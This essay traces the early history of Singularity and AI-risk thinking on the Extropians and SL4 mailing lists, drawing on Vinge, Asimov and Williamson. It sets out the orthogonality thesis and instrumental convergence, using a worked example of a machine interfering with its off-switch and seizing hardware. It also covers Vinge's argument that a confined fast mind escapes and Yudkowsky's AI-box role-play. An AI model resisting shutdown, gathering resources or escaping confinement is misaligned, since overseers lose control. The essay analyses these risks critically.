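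The public archive of the Extropians list includes posts from 1996 and 1997, as Wei Dai, who put a copy online, pointed out in the comments on *AI Risk & Opportunity*. Muehlhauser had thought in 2012 that everything before 1998 was private. The official archive of the successor list, ExI-Chat, starts in October 2003, according to Turing Church's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics*. A searchable version of the old list, which its maker describes in *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, contains 130,000 messages by about 2,000 people. With the successor list added, it contains 256,000 messages.

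The gap in the public archive from 1991 to 1996 skews the evidence about influence. Yudkowsky arrived late enough that nearly everything he wrote is public. Bostrom joined in 1995 and Hanson was already writing about uploads in 1994, so any message where either mentioned a formative novel may be in the private part. The gap also makes 1996 look more like a beginning than it was. *A Double Feature on the Extropians* describes constant surprise at how much of the modern debate about AI and existential risk was there in that year, but by then the members had been arguing for five years.

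### Hanson puts Vinge on trial

Hanson thought conversations about the Singularity ranged too widely for anyone to examine the idea properly. In 1998 he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of it, and 13 did, including the novelists Gregory Benford, David Brin and Damien Broderick. I. J. Good was invited but did not contribute. Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* records that Vinge replied to each comment and that an open discussion followed on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September.

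Hanson's own comment disputed the claim that smarter minds would produce still smarter ones ever faster. Economists, he wrote, had found little sign of a simple link between intelligence and growth. If everybody suddenly thought faster, some kinds of work would become cheaper and the world would become richer once, but it need not grow any faster afterwards. Computers had already made engineers much more capable without speeding up the improvement of chips, because the design problems had become harder too. On 18 September he used similar evidence against Yudkowsky's calculation. The world's population had tripled since 1930, he argued, but the time computers took to double in power had not shrunk to match, and nobody would expect it to halve if the number of chip researchers doubled next year.

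The second claim was that superhuman minds would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish. Hanson answered that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly at all. Since people can think abstractly, somebody could explain a much better mind to them, at least in general terms. He added that even a very stupid computer can follow almost anything if the explanation is detailed enough. He complained that the word "unknowable" had become "a mental block" for many intelligent people and asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who used it to stop others from speculating.

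Vinge conceded a good deal to Hanson, saying that he had no "killer argument" on the other side, only an intuition. Over the past five or ten years, he said, he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible, in which a superhuman might have a fairly ordinary decision-maker at the top and a vast society of lesser processes underneath that gave it extraordinarily good intuition. He still leaned towards the strong claim but was content to defend a mild one, that progress would be less knowable than in the past. He added that if the change came slowly, speculating about it was a matter of life and death.

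He was also less certain than his admirers that the Singularity would happen. On 15 September he ranked the possibilities, and the second was that there would be no Singularity because people never learned to manage complicated software.

Bostrom made the objection that mattered most for the institute's later work. He separated three ideas that people confused: very fast progress, superintelligence, and unpredictability. He pointed out that if the Singularity were unpredictable, nobody would have any reason to try to make it turn out well, because nobody could foresee the effects of their actions. He thought people could predict a good deal about a superintelligence from the values its makers gave it, and that intelligence alone would not make it revolt in favour of some worthier goal. He saw "nothing implausible" about a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the matter of the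 universe into as many park benches as possible, except that it was hard to imagine why anyone would build it.

This is close to the orthogonality thesis, and it appeared in the same collection as Yudkowsky's comment, which took the opposite view. Yudkowsky, still sure that superintelligent beings would be moral, warned readers that his first allegiance was to the Singularity, not humanity. He admitted that he could be "suicidally wrong" if morality was not a matter of truth. He also thought that giving an AI arbitrary goals was a terrible idea. A command to serve humans would fail if "humans" could come to mean robots, a point he credited in a parenthesis to Greg Egan and Asimov. Their fiction had helped him see that a goal can go wrong, but he concluded that programmers should not impose goals at all. A philosopher had argued for the correction in September 1998, without using a story,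 but Yudkowsky took years to accept it.

### The novelists' doubts

The three novelists were no more credulous than the researchers, and they thought more about the rest of humanity. Benford, who was also a physicist, said that most people would not take part, and that those who did would still need to protect their power supplies and other necessities from the envy of those who didn't. Vinge replied that those who took part would probably soon have their own infrastructure.

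Brin placed the Singularity in a long series of hopes for transcendence that included Marxism, eugenics and space colonies. He noted that such hopes often came with contempt for a society that was unkind to "bright philosophers, or nerds". He still believed a singularity was coming, because weapons of mass destruction were spreading and everyone was doomed unless wisdom grew rapidly. "The alternative is simply too awful to accept," he wrote, which is a reason to hope for a singularity but not to expect one. Broderick, who called the event the Spike, asked whether it was any better than a cargo cult. He wanted hard thinking and public discussion instead of reverence, since people who put off the analysis because the idea seemed frightening or silly would lose the chance to influence what happened.

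Vinge noticed a similar temptation in himself. He felt "great emotional resonance" with Yudkowsky's comment, and said this should make him careful. Yudkowsky had argued that the Singularity was both good and nearly inevitable, a combination that had helped many ideologies succeed whether or not they were true. Vinge admitted to Brin that he had probably come to the subject hoping logic and technology would lead to conclusions that suited some inner need.

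Hanson had wanted to pin down Vinge's concept, but on 16 September he gave up, writing "O.K. Uncle." He now thought Vinge meant only that big changes would come when there were superhumans, and that Vinge would not defend his opinions about how soon or how fast. Those were the opinions Hanson objected to. He had said during the discussion that most people would allow that such changes were possible over a billion years, whereas Vinge suggested a few years.

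Yudkowsky had not wanted to discuss Vinge's concept. He told Hanson that Vinge had not invented the Singularity but only "noticed it", and that his own question was about "*Earth's* Singularity". Two years after he found the idea in a library book, he was treating the Singularity as a natural object that various people had observed. He made the same assumption in a parody of the Bible on 18 September, in which each observer sees the Singularity according to his profession. The economist finds that it will proceed at a knowable pace. The science fiction writers have watched rubbish crowd their books off the shelves and governments ruin the space programme, so they conclude that others will obstruct the superintelligent. The parody is a good joke about bias, but it doesn't allow for an observer who finds no Singularity.

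*A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) reprinted eight of the comments, but not Yudkowsky's. Hanson and Yudkowsky continued to disagree about the speed of change, and the institute published a later round of their argument as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

### What a butterfly knows about people

Hal Finney made the most original argument against unknowability. On 7 September he reposted a message from July about a popular analogy, in which posthumans are as far above people as people are above insects. According to the analogy, people should expect to understand nothing about posthumans, just as insects understand nothing about human society. Finney argued against this in several steps.

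1. Insects probably do not understand anything. They may be closer to small robots than to dim observers. Their failure to understand people therefore gives no information about what happens when a creature that does understand things meets a superior one.
2. To repair the analogy, one has to find something that insects do have. Finney suggested a model of the world, which evolution has built into their behaviour. A butterfly finds flowers, avoids predators, and rests when it needs to.
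3. One can then ask whether this model works on humans, at the level of detail it attempts. Often it does. Butterflies avoid large animals, and some of the people they meet would like to catch them. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived in human company.
4. Once repaired, the analogy supports a different conclusion. People may be unable to follow a posthuman's thoughts and still be able to predict some simple things about its behaviour, perhaps from general principles of selection and evolution such as those Hanson used.

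Finney's argument succeeds as a reply to the comparison with insects, which was supposed to show that nothing at all could be known. Hanson's goldfish argument strengthens the first step, since people can reason about situations their ancestors never faced.

Finney's argument is much less reassuring about survival. His insects are the successful ones. A butterfly's rule about large animals works against people with nets because predators had already been catching butterflies for millions of years, but it is useless against insecticide or a new car park. The butterfly's model fails when humans do something no earlier animal did, and those are the cases that wipe out whole populations. Insects also had many generations to adapt, while people might meet a superintelligence only once. Finney claimed only that people could predict "some aspects" of posthuman behaviour, and his argument does not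 show that these would include the aspects that decide whether anyone lives.

Damien Sullivan went further than Finney and denied that there was any gulf between human and superior minds. He thought that any undamaged human mind could in principle comprehend whatever a superior mind could, given enough time and data, and that the two differed as a computer with little memory differs from one with a lot. He also suggested that the Singularity had already happened. He borrowed the advanced civilisations of a Vinge novel as a comparison, which he called "literary abuse", and argued that Western companies already make things, such as the Boeing 747, that are too complicated for any one person to grasp. If that counts as superintelligence, people have lived with it for some time and can still make plans.

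### Future shock levels and SL4

Debates of this kind kept returning to first principles. To avoid this, Yudkowsky announced a new list in April 1999 for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity as fast as possible. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST*, called the Extropians list its parent and repeated complaints that the older list had too little practical discussion, too many members without resources, and too many poor posts. He hoped to attract internet tycoons, AI researchers and science fiction authors. The authors, like webmasters, were to help as popularizers. The rules excluded ethics, apart from brief mentions, and any discussion of whether a future was desirable in principle. They therefore left the question that later became the institute's main business to the Extropians list.

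In the same year he published a scale of "future shock levels", which sorted people by the futures they could discuss calmly.

| Level | What no longer shocks | Typical people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everyday modern technology | Most of the public |
| 1 | Virtual reality, living to a hundred | Programmers, early adopters |
| 2 | Medical immortality, travel between planets | The average science fiction fan |
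| 3 | Nanotechnology, human-level AI, uploading | Extropians and other transhumanists |
| 4 | The Singularity and the end of life as people know it | Singularitarians |

The scale was partly advice on persuasion. Somebody still nervous about virtual reality might listen to talk of medical immortality, but would probably recoil from uploading. The Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels* recommended the scale as a tool of "memetic engineering" and suggested that careful wording could move people up the scale. Foresight, which promoted Drexler's ideas about nanotechnology, added that it was not endorsing any level as correct.

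Science fiction readers are only halfway up this scale, which suggests that Yudkowsky did not think the genre alone made anyone a Singularitarian. His own father was an example. In August 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) told the list in *PS* that a number of science fiction fans knew his father, who was going to that year's world convention. But his father was not a transhumanist, had not read his son's web pages, and had always thought the whole business was youthful folly.

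Shock levels are easily mistaken for a measure of correctness. In October 2000 Yudkowsky had to remind the list that they measured which ideas people could consider calmly, not what people knew. *Shock Levels are Point Estimates*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the levels exist only because each futurist imagines one future. Somebody who knew little but spread his belief across many possible futures would doubt many technologies that are possible and believe in many that are not, so his total across all technologies would not be reliably lower than an expert's. The post made an exception for level four, which depends on a single technology. A former Singularitarian replied that he could talk comfortably about any scenario without believing it, and that the people who consider the higher levels more correct are those who have reached them. In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky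 himself called "I shock you therefore I'm right" one of the most annoying of all non-sequiturs.

SL4 took its name from the top level. The *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first message to 6 February 2000, less than six months before the institute's founding. Yudkowsky had also prepared for the founding on the Extropians list, where he asked members in *History of ExI and Foresight?* (1999) how such institutes had found their first funders and volunteers. SL4 was moderated more tightly than the Extropians list. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) described it as a "topic focus" list, not a "free speech" one, which preferred advanced subjects to rehashing the basics. This saved time, but it also made doubts about the basics off topic, so newcomers had to accept assumptions that people had brought from their reading and defended on the Extropians list.

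By May 2004 the institute was posting its newsletter, *The SIAI Voice* (2004), to SL4. The list had good discussions, including reports of experiments in which one person played an AI trying to talk another into releasing it. By 2011 the list was nearly silent, and LessWrong was about a thousand times as active.

### How much the others owed to novels

Fiction influenced Yudkowsky more than was typical of the circle. Hanson praised Vinge's stories for "fresh insights into future minds" that he thought standard science fiction had missed, but he credited those insights to Vinge's use of existing sciences of the mind. Hanson, then, took the science as his authority and saw a good novel as a way to work out its consequences.

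Bostrom and Sandberg did not rely on stories in their 1998 contributions. Sandberg asked whether new technology would let a small group leave everyone else behind, and answered with the history of how inventions spread. In the 1980s Swedes called the mobile phone the "yuppie's teddy bear", but a decade later a sizeable share of them owned one. Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* discusses forerunners including Benjamin Franklin, who wished he could be preserved in a cask of Madeira to see America a hundred years later.

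More called the Singularity "a wonderful plot device" but doubted that it described the likely future. He expected a "Surge", in which superintelligent machines would still need money and the cooperation of slower people. More had dreamed of disintegrator guns as a boy, and his doubts show that someone could love science fiction without expecting a Singularity. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, has credited his early belief in human-level AI to Kurzweil's non-fiction book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

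Wei Dai was active on the Extropians list from 1997 to 2003 and on SL4 from 2002 to 2008, according to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*. People like him who were active on both lists carried arguments from one to the other, and members could learn an idea there without having read the novel it came from.

### *Accelerando* and the basilisk

Ideas also travelled from the lists into fiction. The British novelist Charles Stross posted on the Extropians list, and in February 2001 he reposted there a message he had written the day before for a science fiction newsgroup. His novel *Accelerando*, published in 2005 after five years' work, follows three generations of a family through a singularity. Manfred, an inventor, can barely remember who he is without his smart glasses. His daughter Amber uploads her mind and leaves for another star in a tiny ship. Her son lives in a solar system that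 machines have largely dismantled to make computers.

A co-founder of the Extropy Institute, commenting on Roots of Progress, recalled Stross saying he got all the book's ideas from the list. Stross gave the list less credit when he spoke to AFP twenty years after publication. He named it among his inspirations and remembered "interesting and very odd people" with a strong libertarian bent. He also said he had been an overworked programmer at a company growing exponentially, and was trying to capture the future shock he was living with.

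*Accelerando* appeared too late to have influenced the founding of the institute. A later reader who had met the same ideas on LessWrong might still take the novel as independent support for them, when both had drawn on the same mailing list. Stross does not offer it as support for anything. He told AFP that the movement was what happens when bright, technically minded former Christians "reinvent religion". In 2023, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, he said of science fiction writers that "we're not futurists, we're entertainers!"

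Sometimes the community borrowed only a word from science fiction. In David Langford's story "BLIT" (1988), certain computer-generated images, which became known as basilisks, kill anyone who looks at them, much as a bad input crashes a program. In 2010 a LessWrong member called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who knew it was possible but did not help create it. Yudkowsky deleted the post, and the idea became famous as "Roko's basilisk" because hearing the argument was supposed to be enough to put a person in danger.

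The name "basilisk" made the argument sound stronger than it was. Langford's images work on everybody with a human brain, whatever they believe, but Roko's threat works only if the machine will exist, will care what people did before it was built, and will gain something by punishing them when it is too late to influence them. A critic can reject any of these assumptions, but the name encourages people to look away before checking them.

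## A Fire Upon the Deep and the idea of a hostile superintelligence

In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), which shared the 1993 Hugo Award for best novel, Vinge imagined an archive containing a hostile superintelligence that could destroy civilisations. The novel does not seem to be the origin of the institute's fears, because Yudkowsky knew it in detail by 1998, when he still believed that superintelligent beings would do what was right.

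### The Blight and the Zones of Thought

Researchers from a human civilisation called Straumli Realm wake a superintelligence, later known as the Blight, while exploring an ancient data archive. They know that such archives can be dangerous, but think they are browsing safely. The Blight gradually takes over their laboratory, and when they finally realise this and flee in two ships, it destroys one of the ships. It then conquers Straumli Realm and several other civilisations, controls the minds of their people, and kills a rival superintelligence called Old One.

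Vinge divides the galaxy into four zones with different physical laws. In the Unthinking Depths, around the centre, hardly any intelligence is possible. Earth lies in the Slow Zone, where people can think but machines cannot, and nothing travels faster than light. Artificial intelligence and faster-than-light travel work in the Beyond. Superhuman beings called Powers live in the outermost zone, the Transcend. A ship's computers become steadily less intelligent as it flies inwards.

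The zones let Vinge write about superhuman minds without having to think like one, because he could keep most of the action among ordinary people in the Beyond. They defeat the Blight with Countermeasure, a weapon smuggled out of the laboratory, rather than by outwitting it. The hero, Pham Nuwen, can use Countermeasure only because Old One put the necessary knowledge into his head. It pushes the Slow Zone, where the Blight can't survive, outwards by thousands of light years. This also wrecks thousands of civilisations and kills trillions.

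The Blight is unusually nasty for a Power. Most Powers have mysterious purposes and take little interest in the races below them. Their indifference is fairly safe, presumably because they have to live in the Transcend and have little use for anything elsewhere. On Earth, no such boundary would separate people from an indifferent superintelligence, which might want the same energy and materials they do. Vinge's zones made the story possible, but they also hid this danger, which the institute later worried about most.

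### "The Powers will be ethical"

By 13 November 1996 Yudkowsky was writing about "Powers" on the Extropians list, in a thread named after the Zones of Thought. The word probably came from Vinge, though Yudkowsky may have picked it up from other list members. He did not say in the thread that he had read the novel. He thought people were responsible only for producing something smarter than themselves, and should leave any later problems to the Powers.

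Yudkowsky was sure that the Powers would be good. *My Childhood Death Spiral* traces this belief, that superintelligence implies "supermorality", partly to arguments with his parents. When he questioned their religion, they told him that experience and wisdom mattered more than intelligence, and he decided that people who said this did not understand intelligence. Later, when somebody objected that a superintelligence might not be moral because being a good person took wisdom, he thought he was hearing the same excuse. He reasoned that he had used his intelligence to work out his own ethics, and that nobody could explain the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard puzzle about cooperation, to a chimpanzee. This argument suggests that ethics requires some intelligence, but it doesn't show that a sufficiently intelligent being would be ethical.

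On 3 December 1996 Yudkowsky gave the list a more careful argument. People pursue most goals for the sake of other goals. Someone might cross a room to get a tissue to stop his nose itching. If a tissue is already within reach, he has no reason to cross the room, so it is useful to check whether a goal is still justified. A Power would check all its goals, including any drives that evolution or its programmers had given it, until it found one that justified itself. Yudkowsky called this the Meaning of Life and expected it to be the same for every mind. He offered an "Interim Meaning of Life" for people who had not yet found it in the announcement of his web pages, *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996): "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

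The argument fails at its last step. A mind can judge an action by the goal it serves, as when it crosses the room to stop an itch. But it has nothing by which to judge a goal it wants for no further reason, so it may keep wanting it. Yudkowsky compared the Meaning of Life to the First Cause of the universe, but the comparison assumes that such a goal exists.

Yudkowsky was equally confident that a Power would not care about staying alive. On 22 November he asked why it would keep "an archaic, destructive, and unpleasant imperative like survival". He regarded survival as an instinct left over from evolution and thought a Power would erase it. He also thought Powers would have no enemies, because they would all reach the same ethical conclusions.

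In December another member wrote that superintelligence need not come with better values, and suggested building certain values permanently into the machine. Yudkowsky replied that this line of thought was "THE GREATEST KNOWN DANGER TO HUMANITY!" He argued that a Power would eventually struggle against the restriction and win, and might emerge unstable enough to crush everybody. Even if the restriction held, he expected something like Williamson's "With Folded Hands", in which well-meaning robots leave people with nothing to do. He was already using a story about machine takeover as a warning in 1996, but he was warning against the kind of work that the institute later took up.

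Yudkowsky was less cheerful by 1998, when *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) reduced the fate of humanity to three questions: whether superintelligences would need atoms, whether they would value humans, and, if they did, whether they would upgrade people by force. If they needed atoms and did not value humans, he wrote, "we're dead." He saw excellent arguments on both sides of each question and admitted he did not know the answers. He did not yet accept that a superintelligence might kill people in pursuit of a pointless goal.

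Yudkowsky's plans did not change. A year later, he wrote in *The Plan to Singularity* that the project would succeed once a single superhuman mind was strong enough to prevent disaster and decide what happened next, but he did not say what it should decide.

### If he had started with the other book

In 2012 a commenter on Muehlhauser's timeline wondered, in a bracketed aside, whether Yudkowsky would have invented Friendly AI several years earlier if *A Fire Upon the Deep*, rather than *True Names*, had introduced him to the Singularity. The commenter also wanted Muehlhauser to describe Vinge as a professor of computer science, because so many people dismissed AI risk as science fiction.

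*Singularity Analysis* is strong evidence against the idea, which is plausible at first sight because the novel shows a superintelligence enslaving people, while the note that converted Yudkowsky says only that the world will pass beyond human understanding. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky lists sixteen reasons why superintelligences might leave humanity alone or interact with it only in limited ways, and he illustrates most of them with novels. Vinge's zones are the seventh. Yudkowsky calls them "not plausible" but makes up an explanation for them anyway. In this explanation, thought uses up a substance called "eganite", beings at the centre of the galaxy consume most of it, and the Blight could kill Old One because the Blight was stealing eganite.

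The sixteenth item on the list in Yudkowsky's essay is that superintelligences might end up with essentially arbitrary goals, perhaps ones that humans had programmed. He rated this "very slightly plausible" and named no novel to illustrate it. The Blight, the hostile superintelligence in *A Fire Upon the Deep*, appears nine items away on the same list, but he did not connect it with the idea of badly chosen goals.

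The commenter could reply that first impressions matter, and that by 1998 Yudkowsky had a theory to defend. This is possible, since no dated record shows when he first read the novel. But the arguments with his parents probably came before both books, and his theory already included an answer to the idea of a hostile superintelligence. As he reconstructs it in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, anybody who said that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity was claiming either that wiping out humanity was right, or that nothing was right, in which case building the machine could not be wrong. A reader who believed this could easily dismiss the Blight as Vinge's mistake about how Powers behave.

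A higher estimate of the danger would not have been enough either. On 7 September 1998 Yudkowsky told the list that his dedication to the Singularity was "fairly unaffected" by whether the probabilities of the darkest outcomes, including human extinction, were 0 or 90 per cent. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he denies that "science fiction exalting the siblinghood of sentience" was his ultimate flaw. He thinks such fiction could not have led him astray if he had held himself to a higher standard of rigour.

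The commenter's view has some merit. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky argues that his reasons for starting work on Friendly AI did not matter. He says he improved because he was finally trying to specify a morality in terms a programmer could use, and he learned through practice what was wrong with his ideas. If any reason would have been enough, fear of the Blight might have led him to start that work in 1996.

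But the doubt Yudkowsky admitted in 2000 was very mild. He asked what people might prefer if life turned out to be meaningless, which he could consider without giving up his belief that it had a meaning. A reader in the *Rationality Reading Group* discussion noticed that this shifted the question from what "is" right to what some people actually want. Friendly AI then served as insurance. *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* describes how this let him admit a 10 per cent chance that he had been wrong, and later 20 per cent. Taking the Blight seriously would have meant giving up his central belief all at once. He had refused to do that when a list member challenged it in 1996, and again after Bostrom's park benches in 1998.

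In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky recalls believing that if humanity survived nanotechnology, the Singularity would be too smart "to be corrupted or lost", and even after he took up Friendly AI as insurance, he did not really feel that it could fail. According to *My Naturalistic Awakening*, in 2001 he did not think he knew whether a superintelligence could turn everything within its reach into paperclips. The idea of an optimization process, which he got from his own unfinished story, convinced him that it could.

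That story had no villain, and the effect at its centre had no mind. This helped because as long as he pictured an agent that wanted things, he could also picture it realising that its goals were not what its programmers had meant. He could not picture a physical effect that forced an outcome realising this. The Blight schemes and conquers like a person, so he could have gone on picturing such a realisation. The counterfactual is therefore probably wrong, and a more frightening monster would not have helped him much.

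### Danger without malice

Malice can make a fictional machine dangerous, but the story gives no reason to expect malice in a real one. Critics can fairly point out that a computer has no ancestors who fought over food and mates. The institute needed an argument that applied to machines without ill will, and the usual one combines the orthogonality thesis with instrumental convergence. Bostrom set out both in his 2012 paper "The Superintelligent Will". The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had made much of the case for instrumental convergence in his 2008 paper "The Basic AI Drives".

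The orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. It concerns which minds are possible, not which ones developers will build. The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. For example, a very simple mind could not hold a goal too complicated for it to represent, and a mind that wanted to be stupid would not stay superintelligent for long.

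A simple argument for the thesis starts with a program that predicts the results of every available plan, scores them, and carries out the plan with the highest score. If somebody changes one line so that it picks the lowest score, it predicts as well as before but works toward the opposite result. Its skill at prediction and planning did not determine which result it worked toward. The argument is fairly convincing for machines with a separate scoring step, and less so for minds without one.

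Instrumental convergence is the claim that certain intermediate goals are useful for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Bostrom's examples were staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives" and expected them to appear unless designers deliberately counteracted them.

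Suppose a machine's only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible in a year, and it produces a million a day. There is a 10 per cent chance that its owners will switch it off for good at the end of the first day. It could spend that day reducing the chance to 1 per cent, and the next ten days getting ten times as much hardware.

| Plan | Expected digits |
|---|---|
| Just calculate | 329 million |
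| Interfere with the switch, then calculate | 360 million |
| Interfere, get more hardware, then calculate | 3.5 billion |

The machine is not hostile to its owners, who enter its calculation only as a probability. The figures would be the same if it wanted to list prime numbers at the same rate. For the argument to hold, the machine must know about the switch, be able to affect it, plan ahead, and want more digits without limit. A machine that wanted only the first million digits would finish on the first day and gain nothing from either precaution, so the claim applies to many goals but not all. A machine that expected its owners to catch it interfering would also do better not to interfere.

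Yudkowsky's 1997 design may be an even purer example, because it had no definite final goal. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he concludes that it would have filled the universe with generic tools, "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use". He does not explain why, but his old posts suggest a reason. A machine looking for the Meaning of Life does not know what it will need, and computers and energy are useful for almost anything. If it never finds a meaning through logic, it will keep collecting them forever. It would also have to survive to finish the search, so it would have the survival imperative he had dismissed as archaic in 1996, even though it had not evolved.

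The main objection is that a really intelligent machine would work out what is good and lose interest in pi. The young Yudkowsky put this better than many later critics. In *Singularity Analysis*, he argued that a self-improving mind would redesign itself repeatedly. An arbitrary goal would have to survive every redesign, because with nothing to support it, it would not come back once it faded. A goal with good reasons behind it would gain support as the mind learned more. He gave an 85 per cent chance that, beyond some level of intelligence, the logical goals were certain to win. He noted that clever people already replace the goals evolution gave them. A more recent version of the argument adds that evolution built people to breed, but also gave them a general ability to reason, which they used to discover morality.

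The standard reply is that the mind would choose each redesign according to the goals it has at the time. If the machine lost interest in pi, it would calculate fewer digits, so it would judge that change to be bad. It could rewrite its goal but would have no motive to, as in the example of Gandhi and the pill that Yudkowsky later used. It might learn everything about ethics and use the knowledge only to predict what people will do. The comparison with evolution doesn't help the objection much either, because people who use contraception are acting on other desires, most of which evolution also gave them, and not on pure logic. Their example does show that a mind can end up with goals its maker did not select for, which is a concern for anyone training one.

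This reply is good but not conclusive. It assumes that the machine can foresee the effects of its own redesigns, which the institute's research on successors found very hard to guarantee. The machine's goals might therefore change by accident, though there is no particular reason to expect accidental changes to produce good goals. Some philosophers also hold that nobody can truly understand a moral reason without being motivated by it. If they are right, the thesis fails for any machine with that understanding. Bostrom answered that a machine might be extremely capable without having moral beliefs of that sort.

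Roko, later known for the basilisk, raised a different objection in the comments on *My Naturalistic Awakening* in 2008. He denied that every mind is an optimization process, and said he had seen no evidence that minds become one as they modify themselves. He described a program that repeatedly puts the world into state A and then state B, and said that it did not maximise the value of any state. A reader called Shane suggested scoring whole histories instead, giving 1 to a history that alternates between A and B and 0 to any other. Roko answered that, by this method, every possible agent maximises something.

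He was right, and his point limits what instrumental convergence can show. Shane's scoring describes the alternating program correctly, but the program will still not resist being switched off, because it never predicts what would happen if it were. The danger comes from machines that choose actions by predicting their results. Neither thesis establishes whether advanced AI must work like that. Yudkowsky agreed that humans are not maximisers in the strict sense, but held to his insight.

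### The prisoner and the slow guards

If many machines would want more resources, confining them is an obvious precaution. Drexler thought people could confine a superhuman machine, examine its results and use them safely. Vinge replied in his 1993 essay that confinement was "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being prisoners in their own homes, able to exchange only limited data with masters who thought a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that the prisoners could find a way to escape over several years of their own time.

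At that ratio, a year for the prisoner is about 32 seconds for the guards. A guard who takes ten seconds to answer a message gives the prisoner almost four months to prepare for every possible answer, and a guard who takes an hour for lunch gives him 114 years. The prisoner doesn't need to be cleverer than the guards. Vinge called a mind that was only faster "weakly superhuman", and he thought a mind that was actually better would be profoundly different.

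Speed alone is not enough for the prisoner to escape. If the guards accept only ten messages a day, he gets ten chances in about 2,700 years of thought, and a perfectly sealed room would hold him for ever. But Drexler wanted to use the results. If the machine designs a medicine or a computer chip that nobody outside fully understands, its guards have to trust the design or do without it. Using less of the machine's work makes them safer but also gives them less reason to have built it. Vinge saw a similar problem with building rules into the machine's mind. He thought any rules strict enough to work would make it less capable, so competition would favour the more dangerous versions.

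Vinge did not explain why the machine would try to escape. His readers could supply a motive by imagining themselves as prisoners, but a machine need not share the human wish for freedom. Instrumental convergence provides a motive that does not depend on human feelings. A machine that calculates pi, for example, would have reason to get out because most of the world's computers are outside. Yudkowsky later role-played a confined AI and persuaded some of the people acting as its guards to release him, even though he could not think faster than they could.

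## Asimov's Three Laws and stories of wishes that go wrong

Vinge doubted that anyone could build rules into a machine's mind that were strict enough to keep people safe but loose enough to leave the machine useful. The most famous rules of this kind are Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The institute never adopted them, and in its early years it tried to persuade other people not to adopt them either. To explain why instructions fail, it drew more on an older kind of story, in which a wish goes wrong because it is granted exactly as worded.

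### The robot that ran in circles

Asimov first set out the Laws in "Runaround", a short story of 1942, and most of the robots in his fiction have to obey them. In the wording that Wikipedia's *Three Laws of Robotics* (2007) quotes, they amount to this:

1. A robot may not injure a human, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless that would break the First Law.
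3. A robot must protect itself, unless that would break the First or Second Law.

The plot of "Runaround" already depends on the laws failing. Two engineers on Mercury need selenium to repair the cells that protect their station from the heat, so they send a new robot, Speedy, to fetch some from a pool on the sunlit side. They later find him running in a wide circle around the pool and reciting Gilbert and Sullivan. One of the men had given the order casually, so the Second Law pulls Speedy towards the pool only weakly. His makers had strengthened the Third Law because he was so expensive, and a danger near the pool pushes him away. He stays at the distance where the two forces balance, while the men run out of time. One of them finally risks his life by walking out into the heat, and Speedy comes to save him because the First Law outranks the others.

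Speedy has not malfunctioned, and he never breaks a Law. The Laws rank his duties but do not specify how to weigh a careless order against a moderate danger, and his makers had not foreseen this combination. The engineers have advantages that the institute did not expect people to have with a superintelligence. They know how Speedy's mind works, they have a few hours to think, and he fails by doing nothing useful.

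Asimov wrote many variations on this plot. *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong*, published by Brookings, an American think tank, points out that he made up the Laws to drive his stories, and that the stories are almost always about robots that follow them and still go astray. Asimov later added a "Zeroth Law", which ranks above the other three and forbids a robot to harm humanity as a whole. Clarke (1993), an information systems specialist writing before the institute existed, concluded in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* that the stories together disprove the idea that a set of rules can reliably control robots.

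### Machines that protect people too well

Engineers in Asimov's stories can usually fix the problem by the end, but nobody can in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), because the machines are doing what their inventor built them to do.

Underhill sells simple household robots in a small town. A rival starts offering machines called humanoids, free of charge. They follow a Prime Directive, "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". They soon replace the police and the bank clerks and put Underhill out of business. To guard people from harm, the humanoids watch everything people do and forbid whatever might injure them. When people resist, the humanoids operate on their brains, which leaves them happy. Underhill's lodger, Sledge, turns out to be the inventor. His earlier discovery had led to a war that destroyed his planet, so he designed the humanoids to be safe from human misuse,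 which also means that he can't correct them. The two men try to destroy the humanoids' base from a distance and fail. The humanoids operate on Sledge, and Underhill is left sitting with folded hands because there is nothing for him to do.

In 1991 Williamson traced the feeling of the story to his early childhood on an isolated Mexican ranch, where his frightened mother kept him in a crib too long. He resented the protection but could not hate the people who gave it, because he loved them. The humanoids are alarming for a similar reason. They bear nobody ill will, and people do want safety, but the Directive leaves out the other things people want, such as the freedom to take a risk.

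Roger Williams, a programmer in New Orleans, wrote *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* in 1994 and published it online in 2002. Its machine, Prime Intellect, follows Asimov's Laws. In one scene, a related computer says that deliberately hurting a person is as impossible for it as turning into a horse is for a human. Prime Intellect then finds a quirk of quantum physics that lets it alter reality. The First Law forbids it to let people come to harm through its inaction, so it abolishes death. It grants nearly every wish and rebuilds the universe as a store of data that keeps only the properties relevant to humans. It also destroys distant alien life, which might have become a threat and which the Laws do not protect.

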